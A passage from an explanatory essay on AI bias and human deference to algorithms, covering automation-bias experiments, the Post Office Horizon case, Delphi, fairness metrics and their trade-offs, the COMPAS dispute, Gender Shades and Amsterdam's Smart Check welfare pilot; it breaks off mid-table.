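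### How an output gains authority at work

Few people who work with an AI system have compared its record with their own. They go along with it for other reasons, including the form of its output. A caseworker who reads "0.83" may assume that something has been measured to two decimal places. The health algorithm's scores were also precise, but they predicted spending rather than health needs.

People also trust a system's outputs more because their employer has adopted it. An employee reasonably assumes that the employer would not have bought the system without checking it. The employer may have assumed the same about the supplier's other customers, in which case many people are relying on a check that perhaps nobody made.

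Time pressure can also lead people to accept a system's outputs. A caseworker might have to clear 60 flagged claims in eight hours, or one every eight minutes. Agreeing with a flag takes one click, while overruling it requires a written justification that takes half an hour. If she overrules just ten flags, she has used five hours and has under four minutes for each of the other 50. She may think the system is mediocre and still agree with it nearly every time. If she overrules it and is wrong, the file will contain her name and her reasons (a later section covers human reviewers who take the blame for a system).

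The person affected by a decision is usually in a worse position than the person making it, because they have to show that an output is wrong without access to the system. This can happen even when nobody suspects bias. From 1999 the UK Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system whose faults produced false shortfalls. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, who run the branches, and it could prosecute them itself without involving the police. Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters and staff a year. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* puts the later increase at 766%. Hundreds of the convictions were wrongful. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, faced a civil claim instead. He could not prove that the computer had caused his shortfall. He lost in 2007, and an order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted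 him.

Parliament had recently repealed a rule, set by an act of 1984, that anyone relying on a computer's records in court had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had consulted on dropping the rule, and the Post Office had supported the change, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Since the repeal, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the computer may have been faulty, the party relying on its records must again prove that it was working properly. But that party usually holds the evidence of faults.

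The presumption's contribution to the scandal is less clear than campaigners suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it, though that may only mean that nobody thought the point needed arguing. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not prevent. That is probably right about an organisation willing to mislead a court, since it could also have vouched for Horizon under the old rule. Still, the old rule would have required the Post Office to vouch for Horizon, so there would have been someone to question when the faults came out.

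The presumption survived an attempt to remove it in March 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed that courts should admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, understood that the minister would deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, but said this left in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Kidron asked how a person could challenge a mistake without proper access to the system behind it. Ministers had earlier objected that nearly all criminal cases involve computer evidence, so a change could cause long delays. In its call for evidence, the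 government tried to limit this problem by separating material that software generates from material that a device merely captures. Footage of a burglar is captured under this distinction, while a facial recognition match would naturally count as generated.

### Experiments on deference

Experiments can separate deference from these pressures, because the participants have no employer to please and no backlog. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, but some people heard that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each guess moved:

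weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, receives the advice 180 and settles on 169 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people.

Moral advice is a harder test of deference, since users cannot check it by measuring something. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked an early version of OpenAI's chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and received answers both for and against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a man into its path. The study had 767 participants, according to bidt's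 *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*. Their judgements shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. When the choice was whether to push the man, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants nevertheless said the advice had not influenced them.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether people defer to a chatbot or are persuaded by its arguments. People followed bare advice as readily as advice with reasons, even when it supposedly came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, chatbots have no special moral authority, and their influence comes largely from being easy to consult.

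Expertise gives only a little protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
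| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People can adopt the bias of an AI system that advises them. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people to screen job applicants alongside a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel call keeping a human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (2023), based on their own experiments.

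Other studies found less deference. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Simon Myers and Jim Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people in total. Participants trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human. Even those who agreed with the system's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a person. These results can be reconciled with the trolley experiments because Myers and Everett asked people about their trust, while Krügel and colleagues measured how the advice affected people's judgements, and four fifths of the people in the trolley study would have denied any influence.

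People can also fail to follow correct advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Three language models from 2024, working alone, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without them, partly because they left out symptoms and partly because they did not take up correct suggestions. Excessive trust is therefore only part of the problem. Neither these participants nor the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions could reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but that alone does not help people recognise the ones that remain.

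### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system online that answered moral questions from the public. Its makers named it Delphi, after the Greek oracle. A user could type "ignoring a phone call from my friend" and get a short verdict such as "it's rude".

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, describes how they trained a language model to predict moral judgements about everyday situations. For training data, they compiled 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets and called the collection the Commonsense Norm Bank. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and the advice column *Dear Abby*, and the judgements came largely from American crowd workers, people paid small sums for short online tasks. When other crowd workers checked the model's answers to new questions, they accepted about 92%.

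The public soon found that Delphi's answers included that being a white man was more morally acceptable than being a Black woman, and that genocide was fine if it made everybody happy. The researchers strengthened the system's guards against racist and sexist statements, and reported that its accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.9% on statements about race and from 97.3% to 99.3% on statements about gender. They also changed the page to introduce each verdict with "Delphi speculates" and to warn that the answers were extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers and might be offensive.

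Zeerak Talat and colleagues, who audited Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), argued that the problem was the attempt to automate moral judgement, and that better safeguards could not fix it. The crowd workers had described what they found acceptable, and Delphi turned their descriptions into verdicts on what other people should do, without giving reasons and with no one accountable for the verdicts. Talat and colleagues wanted work on machine ethics to focus on present uses of technology and to allow for straightforward accountability.

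Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was an experiment and never an adviser. Their 2025 paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describes it as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants, and acknowledges its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They still defend the research, arguing that millions of people already use chatbots as decision aids and that somebody has to find out how such systems handle moral questions.

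The later description gives the system a much smaller claim to authority. A system that predicts what American crowd workers would say about a phone call can be an epistemic authority on that subject, and 92% is decent evidence that it is. The figure doesn't measure whether the crowd workers were right (a later section asks whether moral questions have correct answers at all). But a visitor in October 2021 saw an oracle's name and a verdict. The warning explaining what the system did came after the offensive answers had spread.

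### When the makers announce a correction

The new accuracy figures for Delphi were an announcement that its makers had reduced a bias. Such announcements might make people defer to a system more, because they suggest that experts have inspected it, or less, because they reveal that it used to be wrong. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human.

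None of the experiments described above told participants that a system had been biased and that its makers had fixed it, so they leave the question open. In a simple, direct test, everyone would see the same outputs, but one group would hear nothing about the system's past, another would hear that it had been biased, and a third that it had been biased and then corrected. The most informative outputs would contain mistakes unrelated to the correction. If the third group accepted more of those mistakes than the first, the announcement would have increased people's trust in the system without good reason.

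Deferring more to a system can also be reasonable after it has improved, but this can make it harder for people it still gets wrong to have their errors noticed. Suppose a welfare agency's system flags 1,000 claimants, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly flagged complain, as do 5% of the rest, so the agency receives 50 justified complaints and 45 unjustified ones. After a correction, only 20 of every 1,000 flags are wrong. If people complain at the same rates, the agency now receives 10 justified complaints and 49 unjustified ones. The share of complaints that are justified has fallen from about half to about one in six, so officials may read them less closely and be more likely to dismiss the ten justified complaints, even though these are as strong as the earlier fifty.

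## How bias is measured and corrected

A system's bias has to be measured before anyone can claim to have reduced it. There are several reasonable measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Developers then correct the system until it does better on their chosen measure.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to flag claimants it may have overpaid, and investigates everyone flagged. The agency has overpaid half of the 1,000 claimants in group A and a fifth of the 1,000 in group B, so the base rates of overpayment are 50% and 20%. The software produces the following hypothetical results.

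| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid, flag (true positives, TP) | 300 | 120 |
| Overpaid, no flag (false negatives, FN) | 200 | 80 |
| Correctly paid, flag (false positives, FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly paid, no flag (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 760 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 40% | 16% |
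| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR), or miss rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 75% |

A correctly paid claimant in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. An official who reads the flags may not notice this, because three in four flags are right in both groups.

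Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this measure. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as it accepted the same share of each. And when base rates differ, a system that never made a mistake would fail, because it would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. Hardt and colleagues prefer equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

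The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) quotes it from US guidelines on employee selection, under which each group's selection rate must be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The result depends on which outcome counts as selection. If a system flags 10% of one group and 5% of the other, the ratio is 0.5 for being flagged, which fails the rule, but about 0.95 for not being flagged, which passes.

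Many systems produce a score instead of a flag. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the property equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(overpaid | score = s, group A) = P(overpaid | score = s, group B), for every s.

Calibration doesn't guarantee equal predictive value. Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores 0.6 or more, and the only scores in that range are 0.6 and 0.9. If half the people flagged in one group score 0.6 and half score 0.9, 75% of the flags are right. If nine tenths of those flagged in the other group score 0.6, only 63% are right, even though each score corresponds to the same probability in both groups.

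Ferrara criticises comparing one such figure with a fixed cut-off, because this ignores the size of the groups. Say an employer hires half the applicants from its most successful group. If it hires three of the eight older Black women who apply, the ratio is 0.75 and it fails the four-fifths test, but one more hire would bring the ratio to 1. If 10,000 people from a group apply, hiring 41% of them would pass, even though 900 more would have got jobs at the 50% rate. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size and show how small a disparity an auditor could detect with the available data.

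### Correcting the data

Developers can correct bias by changing the data (pre-processing), the training (in-processing) or the outputs (post-processing). *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) uses these names, which are the usual ones in the field.

A simple way to correct data is reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose an employer's records contain 500 men, of whom it hired 300, and 500 women, of whom it hired 100. The developers first work out what the records would look like if hiring had nothing to do with sex. The overall hiring rate is 40%, so there would be 200 hired men and 200 hired women. They then give each case a weight:

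weight = expected number of such cases / actual number of such cases

Each hired woman gets a weight of 200/100, or 2, and each hired man gets 200/300, or 0.67. Each rejected woman gets 300/400, or 0.75, and each rejected man gets 300/200, or 1.5. In the weighted records, men and women have the same hiring rate. The developers then train the model so that a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as one about a hired man.

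Reweighting the training data leaves the records intact, but it removes the whole hiring gap from the data, including any part that has a good explanation. It also does not guarantee equal outputs, because it balances the data rather than the model's predictions.

Collecting better data avoids some of these problems and creates others. In 2018 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a varied collection of labelled photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which researchers could use to check their models for bias. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) recounts that people sued IBM under an Illinois law for processing their biometric data without proper consent, and also sued Microsoft and Google for using the collection. IBM withdrew the collection. Other collections of Flickr photographs had been available for years without any lawsuits.

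### Correcting the training

Agarwal and colleagues leave the data alone and change the objective. Their method looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that meet a fairness constraint. For demographic parity, this means:

minimise the error rate, subject to |selection rate of group g − overall selection rate| ≤ c, for every group g.

The developers choose c, the largest gap they will tolerate. The algorithm then works like a game in which one player picks models and the other sets penalties for breaking the constraints.

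1. Train an ordinary model. The penalties start out equal in both directions and cancel out.
2. Measure how far each group's selection rate falls outside the limit.
3. For each constraint, add the violation, multiplied by a step size, to a running total θ, and set the penalty in proportion to e^θ. The penalty therefore rises fastest for the constraint that the models violate most.
4. Convert the penalties into a cost for each decision. If the model selects too few women, for example, rejecting a woman becomes more expensive.
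5. Train a new model on these costs and return to step 2. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing strategy.

Training produces a mixture of models, and the system picks one of them at random for each prediction, so two people with identical records can get different answers. But the system needs data on people's race or sex only during training, not when it makes decisions. The original method handles yes-or-no predictions, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to predictions with more than two possible answers.

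The tolerance c is easy to misread because it limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, not the gap between two groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for standard information sheets on bias-correction methods, includes a sheet for one version of this approach, with a warning that the gap can be up to twice c. If an organisation sets c at two percentage points, one group can be two points above the overall rate and another two points below it, a gap of four points.

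### Correcting the outputs

Hardt and colleagues keep the trained model and change only how people use its score. Suppose a lender gives loans to applicants who score above 50. The lender has records of who repaid, and uses them to work out what different thresholds would do in each group. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Group and threshold | Share of repayers who get a loan | Share of defaulters who get a loan |
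|---|---|---|
| A, 60 | 70% | 10% |
| A, 50 | 80% | 20% |
| A, 35 | 90% | 50% |
| B, 50 | 60% | 15% |
| B, 40 | 80% | 30% |

With a threshold of 50 for everyone, borrowers who would repay are less likely to get a loan if they are in group B. The lender can fix this by lowering group B's threshold to 40, so that 80% of the borrowers who would repay in each group get a loan. Hardt and colleagues call it equal opportunity when these rates match. Many pairs of thresholds would make the rates match, at different levels, and the lender picks the pair whose mistakes cost least.

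Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because the shares of defaulters who get loans must match too, and they are now 20% and 30%. No single threshold for group A in the table approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. But if the lender tosses a coin for each applicant in group A to choose between thresholds of 60 and 35, the average rates are exactly 80% and 30%. Everyone who scores above 60 gets a loan, nobody below 35 does, and those in between have a 50% chance.

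The lender has in effect made its decisions about group A as inaccurate as its decisions about group B. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender now bears the cost of predicting badly for group B and so has a motive to find better data about it. But an applicant from group A who scored 55 and was rejected by a coin toss might want a reason, and the lender can give none except the toss.

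These corrections also require the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat the groups differently. Xiang warns that US courts might find this unlawful (a later section covers the law).

### Why the measures conflict

It would be simplest to correct a system until it passed every test, but the arithmetic usually prevents this. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the pN people who have the property, the system flags a share of 1 − FNR, so TP = pN(1 − FNR). It wrongly flags FP = (1 − p)N × FPR of the rest. Since PPV is TP/(TP + FP), the number of false flags is also TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for FP equal and dividing by (1 − p)N gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses to explain the conflict:

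FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the welfare agency's group A, the false positive rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.6, or 20%, which is 100 of the 500 correctly paid claimants. For group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.6, or 5%, which is 40 of 800. The two groups have the same predictive value and miss rate, so the whole difference comes from their base rates. As long as the base rates differ, the agency can't equalise the false positive rates without making the predictive values or miss rates unequal.

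The agency could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%. It would then make 160 false flags alongside the same 120 correct ones, and the predictive value for group B would fall from 75% to about 43% (120 of 280). The agency would investigate another 120 people needlessly, without making anyone in group A better off. Alternatively, it could cut group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 75%. It would then make 25 false flags and only 75 correct ones in group A, missing 85% of the group's overpayments.

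### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict lay behind a well-known argument in 2016 about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The tool, made by Northpointe, scores people from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts everyone rated above "low" as higher risk.

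| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the predictive values were about the same, so a higher-risk rating meant much the same thing for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Each side was right by its own measure. Even if Black defendants had had exactly the same predictive value and miss rate as white defendants, their false positive rate under the identity would have been 38%, still far above the 23% for white defendants.

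The racial gap remained when ProPublica used a stricter threshold for "higher risk" than the one some critics thought was too low. Counting only the scores that Northpointe labels "high", it found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive one wrongly. Differences in criminal history did not account for the whole gap. Chouldechova found that, among people without a new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

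*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that raised the overall rate of reoffending in ProPublica's data from 36% to 45%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on. A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect record of crime. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some people counted as false positives probably did reoffend, and if police catch one group more often than another, every number in the table could be misleading.

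### The general theorem

Designing a better score could not have settled the dispute. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the property being predicted. The second is that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people who do not have it.

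The reasoning is short. Let y be the average score of people who have the property and x the average score of those who don't, with both averages the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

If the predictions are perfect, y is 1 and x is 0, and the equation holds for any base rate. Otherwise, x and y determine the base rate p, so it must be the same for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem doesn't depend on the source of the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by instinct.

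### Softening the conflict

The theorem rules out a perfect solution, but more accurate predictions make the compromise less severe. If the welfare agency's software improved to a predictive value of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the false positive rate would be 5% in group A and about 1% in group B. Correctly paid claimants in group A would still be four times as likely to face an investigation, but both groups would face far fewer needless investigations.

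Accepting a gap in one measure can also allow much better results on the others. Chouldechova calculates that with equal predictive values, COMPAS could match the two groups' false positive rates only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. But by the identity, both error rates could be equal if the predictive value were 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The score would have to be accurate enough, and a court would have to accept that the same label implied a different likelihood of reoffending for each group. Still, an 11-point gap in predictive value may be better than missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

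Institutions can also change what they do with the output. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds a fixed number of days in jail. Chouldechova shows that among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is then

extra days × (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of white defendants).

If the court added 30 days, the difference would be 6.4 days by ProPublica's figures. If it added only five, the difference would be about one day, with no change to the software. The court could also use the scores to offer help, such as a place in a treatment programme. False positives would then mostly waste money, and the people with most reason to complain would be those the tool missed, who were disproportionately white. Either change would affect how much the error rates matter and to whom, though the rates would remain unequal.

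### Who chooses the measure

Outside the two exceptions, the maker of a score can often cite a measure by which it is unbiased, even though a critic can always find another by which it is biased. Citing a measure is therefore not enough to defend a correction. Whoever chose the measure should also explain that choice to the people who would have done better under a different one.

Developers can choose between fairness measures without noticing. The method of Agarwal and colleagues can enforce demographic parity or equalised odds, but not calibration or equal predictive value. A team that adopts it, perhaps because it is convenient, has therefore ruled out the measures that Northpointe and its defenders used.

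Even a well-chosen measure cannot replace an explanation of how the system works. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders. One bases its score partly on the applicant's race, or on a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. The other uses income, which affects whether people repay and happens to differ between races. Many people would object only to the first, but scores, repayments and race are related in exactly the same way in both cases. No test that uses only those three facts can tell the lenders apart, so an applicant would have to ask what went into the score.

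Anyone measuring bias also has to choose which groups to compare. The argument over COMPAS was about race, but a high score also meant different things for men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so a judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate the risk from women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it, and a woman jailed there because of a high score could have asked the county to explain that decision.

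## How systems behave after their bias has been corrected

A correction can reduce a bias as intended, but it can also shift the bias to another group, remove it only from the figures people monitor, or create a different kind of error. People can check which of these has happened by repeating the original test, running the corrected system on old records to see whose results would have changed, or tracking its results for new people, though these checks don't always agree.

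### A bias that shrank

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. For the study, called Gender Shades, they collected pictures of members of parliament, with a fairly even balance of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly two months later.

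Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Product | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

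The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the product. The error rate for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, did not rise.

It's less certain that the audit caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had left out, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that naming a company pressures it to improve. But nobody had tested those two products in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The three named companies may also have improved more on this kind of photograph than on others. They never received the pictures, but the published study contained enough detail for them to build a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The re-test found 17%, but IBM had counted only answers its software gave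 with at least 99% confidence.

The re-test also did not resolve the questions about police use, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a database, which is what led officers to Choudhury. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When they compared two photographs, many produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. No error rate can settle whether the police should be searching faces at all. By June 2020, IBM and Microsoft had both reduced the bias that Gender Shades found. That month, during the protests against racism in American policing, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law.

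### A bias that changed direction

Amsterdam did more than most governments to correct a system before relying on it. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Rotterdam, which used a similar system for welfare, told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam wanted its own system, Smart Check, to be fair from the start, and gave journalists its code and documents when they asked. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on interviews with the people involved.

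When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, a model the city trained on 3,400 past investigations, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more of the applications with real errors. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

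The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
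| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with non-Western nationalities were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. These results came from a trial in which experts re-examined applications from 2021 and early 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Unusually, the city also ran the same test on its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

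To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, as described in the previous section. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. Parents with full-time care of their children had already received more than their share of wrong flags, and the reweighting made this worse. The city had not looked at parents in its bias analysis.

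Some objections had nothing to do with the size of these gaps. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council asked the city to abandon the experiment. It wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no reweighting could have answered. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to have agreed. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, which is accurate but incomplete.

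In mid-2023, the city ran a live pilot of the corrected model on nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying the applications that needed a closer look.

The model probably flagged too many people because cases that deserved investigation were overrepresented in its training data. They made up more than half of that data, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have gone too far, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. Some of the reversal may also have been chance. Suppose that half of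 the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women. If it treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

The pilot is good evidence that the fairness the city had measured beforehand did not carry over to new applicants, but weak evidence about why. It also can't be used to compare the model's bias directly with caseworkers' bias in the same months, because the model had replaced their screening. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and gave the journalists the totals. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, though the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

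In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the pilot had disfavoured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision".

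Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and has postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city explained that a second person checks every decision on an application, and that staff neither ask about applicants' origin nor record it. These measures may prevent some prejudice, but the lack of records also makes a bias by origin harder to find. The welfare department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. The city does not sort complaints by type, and only four since 2020 have the word "discrimination" in their description. *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the algorithm as out of use but still repeats the claims made before the pilot, that it is fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at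 choosing whom to investigate.

### Gaps that closed on the dashboard

Unlike Amsterdam, which built its own model and could retrain it, many institutions buy their models and can change only how they use the outputs (a later section discusses the supplier's share of responsibility). In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined what such an institution can achieve. They worked with a public college in Ontario that uses an early warning system to predict which new students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them.

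The researchers could not experiment on the real system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records. They treated the replica as a black-box product, applied six published methods for correcting its outputs, and tested the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

Here a "positive" is a student whom the model expects to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded without help but takes up an adviser's time. The table shows both errors for four of the corrections.

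| Correction | Group | Struggling students missed, before and after | Successful students flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias scores, applied to gender | Women | 56% → 84% | 3% → 0.2% |
| | Men | 41% → 73% | 7% → 0.5% |
| Surrogate models, applied to residency | International | 56% → 77% | 2% → 1% |
| | Domestic | 44% → 44% | 8% → 8% |
| Relabelling of borderline cases, applied to residency | International | 56% → 58% | 2% → 2% |
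| | Domestic | 44% → 38% | 8% → 12% |
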